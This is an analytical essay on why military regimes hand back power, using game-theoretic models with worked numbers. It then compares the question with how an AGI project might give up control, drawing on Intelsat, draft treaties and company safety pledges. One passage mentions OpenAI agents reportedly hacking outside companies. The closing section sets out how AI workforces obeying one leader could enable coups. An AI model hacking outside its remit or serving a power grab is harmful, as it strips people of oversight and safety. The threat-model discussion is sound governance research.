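Nigeria's army took power back after the 1979 handover but not after the 1999 one. The best explanation is that a political network survived inside the army the first time. Olusegun Obasanjo oversaw the first handover and governed after the second, and the main thing he did differently the second time was to remove the officers who had held political posts. Oil prices also rose for most of the following decade, and after the Cold War foreign donors put more pressure on coup leaders to hold elections. Pakistan is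 harder to explain this way, because its army has stayed cohesive and political since 2008 without taking over. It may not need to, since elected governments have given it much of what it wants.

### Past coups as a predictor

Statistical studies consistently show that a country with a recent coup is more likely to have another. John Londregan and Keith Poole (1990) studied 121 countries from 1950 to 1982 and found that one coup raised the risk of the next, which they called a "coup trap". Poverty also raised the risk. They found no sign that coups slowed economic growth, so the trap does not seem to work by making countries poorer. Officers may learn from one coup that another can succeed, or rivals may have a reason to strike back. Lasting weaknesses that cause every coup in the series may also explain some of the pattern, and they are hard to rule out completely.

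Milan Svolik (2008) tried to separate democracies that had become safe from those that had only survived so far. Countries with a history of military rule were less likely to become safe. Recessions predicted when a vulnerable democracy would fall, but that history did not. Svolik's later work found that the risk of a coup declines as a democracy ages, while the risk that an elected leader will dismantle it does not decline in the same way. Turkey since 2016 fits that pattern.

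A long period without a coup does not eliminate the danger of another. Thailand's army took power in 2006 after 14 years out of government. Nigeria had been under civilian rule for 26 years when its military detained 16 officers in October 2025. In January 2026 the military announced that some of them would stand trial for plotting to overthrow the government.

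## Why armed rulers accept an exit: explanations from 1986 to 2026

Officers who know they could take power back still need a reason to give it up. Political scientists began to study this systematically in the 1980s. Their first explanations focused on quarrels inside the regime, while most later ones focus on why officers should believe civilians' promises.

### Hard-liners and soft-liners

*Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (O'Donnell and Schmitter, 1986) defines a transition as the interval between one regime and the next. It starts when rulers announce that they will respect more rights and people believe them. The book argues that rulers do this because they have split into hard-liners, who want to keep the dictatorship as it is, and soft-liners, who are willing to talk to the opposition and loosen controls. O'Donnell had already divided the opposition into opportunists who used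 to support the regime, moderates, and maximalists who refuse to negotiate.

Soft-liners usually intend to stop at liberalisation, meaning less repression under the same rulers. Mainwaring gives two reasons why they often can't. First, many dictators mistake the silence they have imposed for support, and once people can speak safely they demand elections. Second, the soft-liners need allies against a coup by the hard-liners, as Geisel did in Brazil, and civilians gain influence in return for their help. Hugo Banzer of Bolivia had no sense that he was losing when he opened an electoral transition in November 1977, but he was out of office within a year.

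O'Donnell and Schmitter thought the safest way to make the transition was a pact, in which leaders on both sides guarantee each other's most important interests. Spain is the usual example. A pact may divide offices between the parties, keep certain policies off the agenda and shut other groups out.

The theory was based on a few countries in Latin America and southern Europe. Schmitter recalls in *Reflections on 'Transitology'* that he and O'Donnell had almost no earlier literature to use and mostly "ransacked" case studies written by other members of their project. Geddes points out that few African transitions fit the argument. Michael Bratton and Nicolas van de Walle studied 42 African countries and found that pressure came more often from below, that rulers resisted for as long as they could, and that nobody made pacts. Their findings are less of a problem for a theory about armies,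 since many of those African rulers were personal dictators, but they do mean that splits inside the regime are not a general cause of democratisation.

### Four groups and one bargain

Adam Przeworski, who worked on the same project, suggested in an early paper, *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, that hard-liners and maximalists care little about risk, whereas soft-liners and moderates try to avoid it. He also modelled the choice of a member of the ruling group who must guess how many others will support reform before supporting it himself. If too few do, the reform fails and he is exposed. Reform can therefore fail to start even when many members of the regime want it, because none will go first.

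His *Democracy and the Market* (1991) turned the split into a game with four players. Hard-liners and reformers make up the regime, and moderates and radicals make up the opposition. Reformers can side with the hard-liners or the moderates, and moderates can side with the radicals or the reformers. The combination of their choices produces one of four outcomes:

| | Moderates side with radicals | Moderates side with reformers |
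|---|---|---|
| Reformers side with hard-liners | Dictatorship survives unchanged | Dictatorship survives with concessions |
| Reformers side with moderates | Democracy without guarantees | Democracy with guarantees |

In the first version of the game, reformers rank a dictatorship with concessions first, democracy with guarantees second, an unchanged dictatorship third, and democracy without guarantees last. With these preferences, they do better by siding with the hard-liners whatever the moderates do, so there is no transition.

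Przeworski's solution is to assume that the reformers have enough support to compete in elections if they get some guarantees. They may then prefer democracy with guarantees to any other outcome. They still have to win over or neutralise the hard-liners, and the moderates have to control the radicals. Roh Tae-woo's position in 1987 was close to that of these reformers, because he had a party and a real chance of winning, while Argentina's generals had neither in 1983.

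Guarantees can also do damage. Przeworski recognised that a transition can get stuck in a regime that limits competition or remains under the threat of military intervention. Critics attacked him and his colleagues for being so ready to compromise with dictators. In *Democratization Revisited*, he answers that they were concerned "first and foremost about stopping the killing", but concedes that they neglected long-term processes.

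A more basic gap in the game is that players can choose "democracy with guarantees" as an outcome, even though guarantees last only if somebody enforces them after the reformers leave office.

### Sutter: guarantees backed by a threat to return

In 1995 the economist Daniel Sutter offered one of the first formal answers. In his model, a new government either keeps its bargain with the officers or breaks it completely. It keeps the bargain because it knows the officers could otherwise return to power. A military regime can therefore negotiate an exit that a ruler without an army could not.

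Fearon and Francois object that governments can usually change the terms of a bargain a little at a time, without ever giving the army a good enough reason to act. Events since 1974 support both sides. Argentina's officers mutinied and won legal protection, while in South Korea no unit resisted Kim Young-sam's step-by-step purge.

### Geddes: why armies leave together

Geddes argued that officers value the army's unity above holding office, and she modeled this as a game between two factions. The majority would rather stay in barracks, and the minority would rather seize power. In each cell of the table, the first number is the majority's payoff and the second is the minority's.

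| | Minority intervenes | Minority stays in barracks |
|---|---|---|
| Majority intervenes | 4, 5 | 0, −10 |
| Majority stays in barracks | 3, −20 | 5, 4 |

Both factions do best in the two cells where they make the same choice. An officer who prefers the barracks gains nothing by leaving government alone. A minority that tries to seize power from the barracks without the rest of the army risks prison or execution, which is why its payoff is −20. Once either faction has moved and looks likely to succeed, the other does best to follow, so a few officers can sometimes bring a whole army into government or out of it.

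In Geddes's account of Spain's 1981 coup attempt, the king telephoned commanders and let each know what the others were likely to do, so the wavering ones stayed in barracks. One of the plotters later said, "The next time, cut the King's phone line!"

In a ruling party, by contrast, every faction does best when the whole party stays in office. Even a faction that is losing an argument still gets jobs and some of the policies it wants, so quarrels inside a party seldom end its rule. In Geddes's data, among regimes that had ended by 1998, military regimes had lasted about 9 years on average, personalist regimes 15 and single-party regimes 23. An economic crisis was also less necessary to end military rule. Income per head grew by 0.4% on average in the year before a military regime fell, but shrank by about 4% in the year before a single-party regime did.

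Geddes's payoffs are illustrative, not measured. The game also has two stable results, so it can show why officers move together but not when. To explain the timing, she relied on outside shocks. All 14 military regimes in power just before the oil crisis of the late 1970s had fallen by 1988. She thought the economic crisis had worsened existing splits.

### What happens to the promises

Geddes doubted that the terms officers negotiate matter for long. An army can enforce an amnesty only if it can still credibly threaten a government that tries to break it, whether or not anyone signed an agreement when the army left power.

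She also found little evidence, in 163 authoritarian regimes, that pacts make democracy more likely. Researchers tend to study the pacts that lasted. Honduran politicians copied a successful Colombian pact in 1971, but their new democracy fell in 1972, and almost nobody writes about their pact. A pact also needs parties that can make their own members obey, and countries with such parties may do well as democracies even without a pact. Similarly, officers strong enough to obtain good terms may have been protected by their strength rather than by the terms.

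Geddes wrote in 1999 that no democratic government had prosecuted more than a few people for the crimes of a dictatorship. Argentina's later trials mean this is no longer true, but they make her claim about promises look stronger.

### Autocratic constitutions

Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo drew a more hopeful conclusion from a wider set of cases. By their count, 39 of the 80 transitions to democracy since 1945 took place under an autocratic constitution. They found that outgoing rulers fared better in these transitions, and that the resulting democracies had more unequal incomes and spent less on redistribution. Popular revolutions rarely led to transitions of this kind.

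The count of 39 covers very different arrangements. In Chile in 1990 and Turkey in 1983, generals had written the constitution with their own exit in mind. The count also includes Mexico in 2000, whose constitution dates from 1917, twelve years before the party leaving power was founded, so it could not have been written to protect the politicians of 2000.

The protection also did not always last. Fearon and Francois list seven examples of transitions under autocratic constitutions, and courts eventually pursued at least four of the rulers, including Kenan Evren, Augusto Pinochet, Slobodan Milošević of Yugoslavia and Pierre Buyoya of Burundi. Milošević lost power in October 2000 and was in a cell in The Hague by the following summer. Buyoya handed over to an elected president in 1993 and took power back in a coup in 1996. In 2020 a Burundian court convicted him in his absence over that president's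 murder. Seven hand-picked examples cannot establish an average, but they suggest that a ruler's first years out of office are a poor guide to the rest of his life.

Albertus and Menaldo sometimes suggest that a constitution works because opponents find it hard to agree on different rules. If so, the text has some force of its own even when the army has grown weak.

### Safer under democracy than under another general

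Debs gives officers a reason to leave that depends much less on promises, since an ousted general is less of a threat to an elected government than to a new dictator. But his argument applies to rulers who already feel threatened and are choosing between successors. An army that is secure in power doesn't have to accept either successor.

*International conflict, military rule, and violent authoritarian breakdown* (2019) adds that Debs's argument cannot explain why some armies give way to democracy peacefully and others violently. Like Bae's account of South Korea, it argues that a lasting foreign threat assures officers that they will keep influence after they leave power. In any given year, a military regime had a 5.8% chance of falling with at least one death if it had no lasting foreign rival, compared with 0.6% if it had one. Violent breakdowns were rare, and the result is less certain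 for the deadliest ones.

Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, reach a similar conclusion from the civilians' side. A new democracy that inherits a strong army wants to reform it as soon as it can. The soldiers know this, so a pay rise may not be enough to stop a coup, because they don't expect it to last. A foreign threat makes the promise of continued pay more believable. Soldiers whose main job has been to control their own population are therefore the least likely to accept civilian rule.

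### Why a written guarantee fails

In the best-known economic theory of democratisation, by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, rulers facing a revolt cannot credibly promise to share wealth, because everyone expects them to take it back once the crowds have gone home. So they extend the vote instead. Fearon and Francois reverse the problem, arguing that rulers would often gain from leaving but the opposition cannot credibly promise to share the gains.

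Their model is easiest to follow with numbers. The paper contains only formulas, so the values here are purely illustrative.

In this example, control of the government gives the army a yearly income of 1, which counts both money and influence over policy. The army values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, so controlling the government forever would be worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. Each year of dictatorship carries a 0.1 chance of a revolution that ends the army's influence permanently and halves the yearly income to 0.5.

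Let V be what staying in power is worth to the army. If the army survives the year, it collects 1 and then faces the same prospect again. So V = 0.9 × (1 + 0.9V), which gives V = 0.9 ÷ 0.19, or 4.74. The opposition can gain only through a revolution, and the chance of one is worth 2.63 to it. Together the two sides expect 7.37 out of a possible 10. The other 2.63 is the expected damage from a revolution, which they could divide between them if the army left peacefully.

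Suppose the army hands over everything in return for a promise of yearly payments. It can still attempt a coup, but because it no longer runs the state, its chance of success is only 80% of its former chance of holding on to power. A coup is therefore worth 0.8 × 4.74 = 3.79. The new government will offer payments worth exactly that much, just enough to keep the army in barracks. Since staying in power is worth 4.74, the army refuses to leave.

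A written veto would not help, because the government could set it aside and offer new terms that are also worth 3.79. The result holds even if leaving weakens the army only slightly, because any loss of strength puts the payments below 4.74. In the model, then, an army never leaves voluntarily if leaving means giving up all its control.

### Why keeping part of the income can work

The result changes if the army keeps direct control of part of the income, for instance through its own companies or ministries it still staffs. The government cannot take this share by passing a law and would have to risk a fight to get it.

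If the two sides fight, the army wins with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and restores the dictatorship, which leaves the opposition with prospects worth 0.9 × 2.63 = 2.37. The opposition wins everything, worth 10, with probability 0.28. A fight is therefore worth 0.72 × 2.37 + 0.28 × 10 = 4.51 to the opposition on average, so it will accept any division that gives it at least that much. The army can have the remaining 5.49, which is more than the 4.74 it would get by staying, so it leaves.

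Suppose the army's strength lasts from one year to the next with probability 0.95, or 20 years on average, after which democracy is consolidated and the army gets nothing. A share of income held on those terms is worth the share divided by 0.145 (1 − 0.95 × 0.9), so the army needs a share of about 80% to reach a value of 5.49. The opposition accepts the other 20% because it expects to control everything in the end.

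Two conditions have to hold. If δ is the value placed on next year, S the yearly chance of survival and β what a revolution leaves behind, the army's strength after leaving must be at least

1 ÷ [1 + δ(1 − S)(1 − β) ÷ (1 − δ)]

of what it was. Here that is 1 ÷ 1.45, or about 0.69, and a weaker army does better to stay. The strength must also be likely to last. If the yearly probability fell below about 0.88, even 100% of the income would not make up for losing it so soon.

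A greater risk of revolution makes an exit easier. If the army's yearly chance of survival were 0.8 instead of 0.9, the minimum strength would fall from 0.69 to 0.53. More destructive revolutions also make an exit easier. The army loses everything however destructive the revolution is, but the opposition inherits the damaged country. The opposition therefore has more to fear from a return to dictatorship and will accept a smaller share to avoid one.

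### When outside rewards help

Foreign governments often offer aid, trade or investment to countries that democratise. Suppose this support adds 20% to yearly income while an elected government lasts, and stops if the army returns. Suppose also that leaving power would cut the army's strength to 0.6.

| Terms of the exit | Army's strength | Share it keeps | Worth to the army | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
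| Promise of payments | 0.8 | None | 3.79 | Stays |
| Direct control of a share | 0.8 | 80% | 5.49 | Leaves |
| Direct control of a share | 0.6 | 60% | 4.12 | Stays |
| Promise of payments, with foreign rewards | 0.6 | None | 2.84 | Stays |
| Direct control of a share, with foreign rewards | 0.6 | 60% | 4.95 | Leaves |

Staying is worth 4.74 in every row. The fourth row shows why foreign money can be wasted. Because the rewards stop after a coup, they do not make a coup more attractive, so the government does not need to share them with the army. In the last row, the army gets 60% of a larger total, which is enough to change its decision. If the rewards are large enough, even an army that faces no risk of revolution may leave. At 20%, it would need to keep at least 0.83 of its strength and expect a yearly probability of about 0.98 that this strength will last.

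This part of the model draws on Myanmar. Aid and foreign investment rose steeply after the free by-elections of 2012, and the generals' relatives and friends, who ran the army's conglomerates, were well placed to profit.

### Why such exits sometimes fail

In the basic model, power-sharing ends in consolidated democracy as long as the army's strength eventually fades. To account for coups, Fearon and Francois add years in which both sides get a warning, such as a crushing election defeat, that the army is about to lose its ability to return to power. The army then has nothing to lose by attempting a coup, because it will get nothing if it waits. Fearon and Francois interpret Myanmar's 2020 election as such a warning.

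Such warnings make leaving less attractive to officers, because the opposition also foresees the coups and demands a larger share before it will join. If the army in the example could expect a warning half the time, its share would fall from 80% to about 68%, and the value of leaving from 5.49 to 5.24. An army close to the minimum strength would then stay.

By the same logic, guarantees are most likely to hold if they lapse gradually, as Chile's did, because no single event then shows that they have ended.

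### What the model leaves out

Fearon and Francois built the model with Myanmar in mind, so its fit to Myanmar is not a test. The 39 transitions that Albertus and Menaldo counted would be a better test. Fearon and Francois do not report how many of the constitutions from those transitions also left the old rulers in direct control of income, which their own argument implies is what should matter. The 80% share is also far larger than most departing armies have kept. This partly reflects the chosen numbers, and "income" in the model includes control over policy. Still, officers in Brazil, Uruguay and South Korea left with much less.

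The model fits weak armies worst. In it, an army below the minimum strength holds on until a revolution removes it, but the Greek commanders of 1974 gave up government in an afternoon and kept no share of income or influence. Geddes's explanation works better here. Fearon and Francois treat the army as a single player that wants only income and influence, both of which a government can reduce. In Geddes's explanation, officers also value unity, which they can recover by going back to barracks, without relying on civilians to provide it. Officers who value unity highly enough may leave without any guarantee.

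Most of these theories also omit protest. Mainwaring agrees that a fully united regime would not liberalise, but he argues that officers often split because of what the opposition does. In Argentina between 1969 and 1973, the military government quarrelled over matters that had little to do with democracy, and some officers came to favour an opening only after mass unrest widened the quarrel. General Alejandro Lanusse, the regime's last president, ended up conceding almost everything he had hoped to prevent. Similarly, in South Korea in June 1987, many officers decided against martial law after crowds had filled the streets.

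Fearon and Francois hold the risk of revolution constant, so a sudden wave of protest cannot start an exit in their model. Their formula can still describe protest that permanently raises the risk. An army less likely to survive in power needs less strength to leave safely, so one that kept 0.6 of its strength would stay if its yearly chance of survival in power were 0.9 and leave if it were 0.8.

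## What could induce an AGI project to give up control: proposals of 2025 and 2026

In Fearon and Francois's model, an army leaves government only if it can keep something that its successors cannot easily take away. Proposals for governing advanced AI raise the question of what an AGI project, the public or private organisation that leads in building human-level AI, could keep in the same way if it gave up control. The project would transfer control of its systems to another body, such as a government, a group of governments or a company with wider ownership.

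### Why anyone would ask for a handover

The main worry is that a temporary lead could become permanent. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from the research nonprofit Forethought, raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI speeds up its own development enough. People outside the project would then have no way to remove its controllers, whether executives or elected politicians.

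Governments might also want to take over a company's project for security reasons. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites research suggesting that companies need government help to stop a determined foreign state from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the system. In her scenario, the US government might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defence. The president could force companies to accept government contracts and could decide who gets the computers needed for training. The companies would stay in private hands, but nobody outside the government's project could train a leading model. Experts disagree about whether the act allows this.

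If a government takes over, someone has to restrain it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think an American national project would carry a high risk of war, losing control of AI and locking in a bad political order, and they list authoritarian power grabs among its dangers. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of new models, and wants the project's leaders to plan from the start for what happens after AGI.

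### What existed in December 2026

In early December 2026 no government was publicly running an AGI project, and the leading American companies had not merged theirs. The closest thing to a joint effort was the Genesis Mission, a US government programme that applies AI to science. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others were contributing tools and computing credits to its consortium. The companies kept control of their own models.

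President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force coordinates federal agencies and has 120 days to report on AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its reported tasks do not include building AI.

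Some people want the government to go much further and nationalize AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that oligarchs cannot be trusted with a weapon of mass destruction. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that every major technological revolution produces calls for political control. As an intermediate option, the government could buy shares in the companies. Deutscher (2026) reported this possibility in June in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*.

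### How the United States gave up its majority in Intelsat

The most detailed precedent in these proposals comes from Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which describes Intelsat, the organisation that owned the first global system of communications satellites. The United States had the technology and the money to build the system alone, but in 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, and told it to work with other countries. The US government wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a system that served only rich countries.

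In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. Each member's votes depended on how much it was likely to use the system, which gave the United States 60.1%. New members could take no more than 17% of the votes between them, and the agreements guaranteed that the American share would never fall below 50.5%. (These figures don't quite fit together, since cutting 60.1% by 17% leaves 49.9%. The starting share was probably nearer 61%.)

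Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 percentage points of the vote from other members as well as the American majority, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

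The United States got these favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. Talks began in 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system, and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. American negotiators had expected to lose influence, because everyone thought the country's technological lead would shrink, and they cared most about the early decisions, especially the type of satellite.

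In this case, a dominant power agreed in advance to give up its majority and then did so. Whether the United States would do the same with AI is less clear because, as Forethought points out, a country that expects its lead to grow has less reason to trade later influence for early control.

Intelsat's member governments gave up control in 2001 by privatising it. Regional satellite systems and fibre-optic cables had taken much of its business, and the end of the Cold War had removed the American political motive for supporting it. Congress had also threatened, in a law passed in 2000, to restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it privatised. Its satellites went to a new company, whose shares went to the organisations that had invested in Intelsat, many of them national telephone companies. A small intergovernmental body remained to ensure that poor countries kept their service.

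### A draft treaty for an international project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the Intelsat model to AI and includes a draft treaty. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply. Other countries, including China, could join later. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join.

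Members would ban training runs above a set amount of computing unless the project approved them. The project would hire one or more companies to build the AI, and shares in the project would determine votes.

| Shareholder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founding members | 15% in total | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half divided equally and half by population | Unclear |
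| Later buyers | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only, not companies |

The United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights or setting limits on the AI's goals, would take two-thirds of the vote, which the United States could just reach with the other founders' 15%. Forethought's summary also lists a requirement that two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine) agree, but this condition is not in the treaty text.

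The omission matters because the United States could make major decisions alone if only allocated shares counted. Until somebody buys the last 23%, it would own 52 of the 77 percentage points already allocated, or 67.5%. It could also decide alone if companies bought the whole 23%, because their shares carry no votes. The founders' separate approval would therefore be the reliable restraint on the United States.

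Under the proposal, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree to decrypt them. Existing cryptographic methods can split a key so that any six pieces recover it and five reveal nothing. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and all the founders' leaders would have kill switches. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept these switches and suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

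Encryption would protect the weights in storage, but running the model means decrypting them somewhere, and whoever controls those machines could then copy them. The treaty text specifies only where the data centres would be and leaves out the divided weights and the kill switches.

The treaty would be an interim arrangement, as Intelsat's was. Members would have to agree definitive terms within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first, and an expert committee could decide whether AGI had arrived. But amendments would need two-thirds of the vote, and the shareholders other than the United States would have only 48%. The United States would therefore have to negotiate by the deadline but could refuse any new terms that reduced its power. Portugal's second pact also set a date for revision, but the officers had no votes in the parliament that could abolish their council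 from that date.

Forethought calls the series a work in progress and does not plan to pursue this line of research further. The proposal's author has also become less sure that an international project is desirable. A companion note in the series suggests a smaller step, in which the United States would pause frontier development for a month once AI crossed agreed thresholds, while other countries drafted treaties.

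### Sharing the profits without sharing control

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving AGI development to one or more government-regulated companies whose shares investors around the world could buy. People in other countries would then gain if the leading company succeeded. Governments could adopt the plan quickly because it relies on existing company law and property rights, though Bostrom does not think it is ideal. But people without savings would own nothing, small shareholders would have little influence over the company, and the host government could still seize it.

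An older proposal, the windfall clause, was meant to benefit people who own no shares. O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues (2020) suggested that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of any profits that were very large compared with the world economy, and that they sign it well before they earned such profits. In one illustrative schedule, a company would pay nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that. If the world economy were $100 trillion, a company with profits of $2 trillion would owe $209 billion.

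A promise to share very large future profits from AI was expected to cost a company little while such profits seemed remote. No leading AI company is known to have signed one. Signing becomes more expensive as the profits become more plausible, so the best time to get this promise may have passed.

### What armies asked for, and what a project might ask for

The proposals' authors did not compare AGI projects with departing armies. The matches in this table are inferences from the military cases.

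| What armies asked for | Counterpart for an AGI project | Who could grant it | What would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty | Legal immunity for staff | Congress, or the president for federal crimes | Courts |
| Fixed budget | Fixed equity share, or ownership of data centres | The body that takes over | Courts, or possession of the machines |
| Reserved domain | Continued charge of safety work | The new owner or a regulator | A contract, and the shortage of other experts |
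| Veto and appointed seats | Board seats, blocking votes or a piece of the decryption key | Shareholders or member governments | Company law, a treaty or the encryption |
| Successor party | Spun-off companies | The new owner | Licences and competition law |
| European Community membership | Access to markets, chips and AI models | Governments that control them | The threat to withdraw access |

**Amnesty.** An AI company's staff would probably fear lawsuits more than prison. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) recounts how more than a thousand OpenAI agents hacked outside companies in July 2026. Victims of a worse incident could sue, and shareholders could sue directors who gave away control of a valuable company. The industry has already asked for an antitrust exemption so that companies can cooperate on safety, a request Townhall calls dubious. The exemption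 would protect future cooperation, whereas an amnesty covers past acts.

A president can pardon federal crimes but cannot stop private lawsuits or state prosecutions, so broad immunity would need an act of Congress. American law may protect people better than South Korean law protected Chun Doo-hwan, who stood trial under a statute that reopened an expired case. In 2003 the US Supreme Court ruled that legislatures cannot revive a criminal case once its time limit has passed. The same reasoning would probably prevent Congress from revoking criminal immunity for past acts. Foreign courts could still ignore that immunity, as when Pinochet was arrested in London despite his immunity in Chile.

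**A fixed budget.** An AI company's owners could ask for a fixed stake in whatever body took over, much as Chile's armed forces had a fixed share of copper sales. If the stake were a fixed number of shares, the new body could dilute it to almost nothing by issuing more. The owners would also have a constitutional claim to compensation if the US government seized their property, but a court might value the company at far less than they think AGI is worth.

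Fearon and Francois's argument suggests that owners would be safer keeping an asset than a promise of income. They could hand over the model but keep the data centres and rent them to the new controllers. This would also let them switch the machines off, so the handover might be incomplete. Public opinion is pushing in the other direction. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes proposals to distribute AI profits to citizens through publicly held, non-voting shares.

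**A reserved domain.** The people who built a system know most about its dangers, so a new owner would have good reason to keep them in charge of safety. COMSAT's management of Intelsat was a similar privilege, and it ended after about 15 years on terms the members negotiated.

AI companies may gain some power to regulate themselves without giving anything up. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea for such a body to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American brokers. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, call it a national self-governing structure. A federal agency must approve the financial body's rules, and an AI version without that supervision would be more like an army that polices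 itself. A government that left safety to the companies could end up as dependent on them as Brazil's Defence Ministry was on the country's generals.

**Vetoes and board seats.** Outgoing controllers could keep a blocking vote on a few questions, such as releasing the weights. Anthropic already has a similar arrangement, a trust that can elect most of its board, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change it without the trustees' consent. Kim mentions calls for governments to hold "golden shares", which would let them block decisions that threaten public safety. Holding a piece of a decryption key is a stronger check than any of these, because the holder can use it without going to court.

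**A successor party.** Former rulers used parties to keep their careers and influence, and a project's staff could do much the same by founding companies that license its technology. Intelsat did something similar in 1998, when it moved several satellites to a new company, New Skies. The draft treaty treats transferring intellectual property to a private company as a major decision, so the United States could not approve it alone if the founders' separate approval applied. A spin-off that took a copy of the weights would be a poor way to give up control.

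Political funding is a closer match to a party of former officials. In 2025 investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. Like a party, such a fund could help protect a project's people after they gave up control, but they don't have to give up control to use it.

**Market access.** Forethought's draft offers countries outside the project a reason not to start their own. If they train no large models without permission and do not attack members, they can buy access to the project's AI and trade in products made with it. They also receive part of the profits and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that break these rules lose all AI-related trade.

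As with European Community membership, the benefit continues only while the recipient complies, so the countries offering it do not have to rely on promises. The harder case is the leading country itself. Forethought suggests that allies could refuse to supply chips or the machines that make them, ban their citizens from working on American projects, or close their markets. It admits that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but argues that governments would behave differently if they thought AGI was close. The threat would be weaker if the project already had all the chips it needed.

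### How companies' promises have fared

These arrangements would mostly begin as promises by the people who run AI companies. OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit in 2015, has the longest record of such promises. Its 2018 charter said that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. No other leading company has come as close to promising a handover, but the charter let OpenAI judge whether a rival qualified.

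In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. In December 2024 it announced a plan to turn the business into a company that the nonprofit would no longer control. Former employees objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, were already examining the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control.

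OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 removed the cap on profits. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company, the right to appoint the company's directors, and a claim to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years. Delaware's attorney general also secured a commitment that the nonprofit's safety committee could stop the release of a model. The company kept its promise of nonprofit control where public officials had the legal power to enforce it, but replaced its promise to limit profits with a negotiated stake for the nonprofit.

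A promise with no outside enforcer did worse. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. The team broke up within a year, and people familiar with its work told reporters that it never received that much.

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The company tightened security when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as the policy required, but in February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is reasonable in one respect, since a careful company that stops alone may only let a less careful one overtake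 it. But a commitment that a company can rewrite when keeping it becomes difficult would not reassure anyone who had to rely on it during a handover.

The most recent promises are in the accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It has no legal force, and the companies agreed to accept monitoring but made no commitment to transfer control.

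On 3 December the signatories met administration officials and set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) adds that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The companies will thus choose their own auditors and set their own standards.

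## Where the comparison between an army and an AGI project fails

Six AI companies could promise audits and safety standards in September 2026 without losing anything they needed to keep working. They would lose far more by giving up control. Many armies have given up power, but partly because they faced pressures that an AGI project might not, including pressure from their own soldiers.

### Soldiers who can refuse

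Officers who wanted to stay in power usually needed other people's help. In 1987 Chun Doo-hwan's commanders doubted that they could sustain martial law, and in 1988 the heads of Chile's other services refused to help Pinochet overturn the plebiscite. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, argues that AI could remove this need once it outperforms the best human experts at work such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

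The first is an AI workforce that obeys one leader. This can come about without anyone planning a coup. In one of the paper's scenarios, an army buys AI-controlled robots in a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority when the two conflict. Historically, plotters have succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening, so a leader would not need to automate the whole army.

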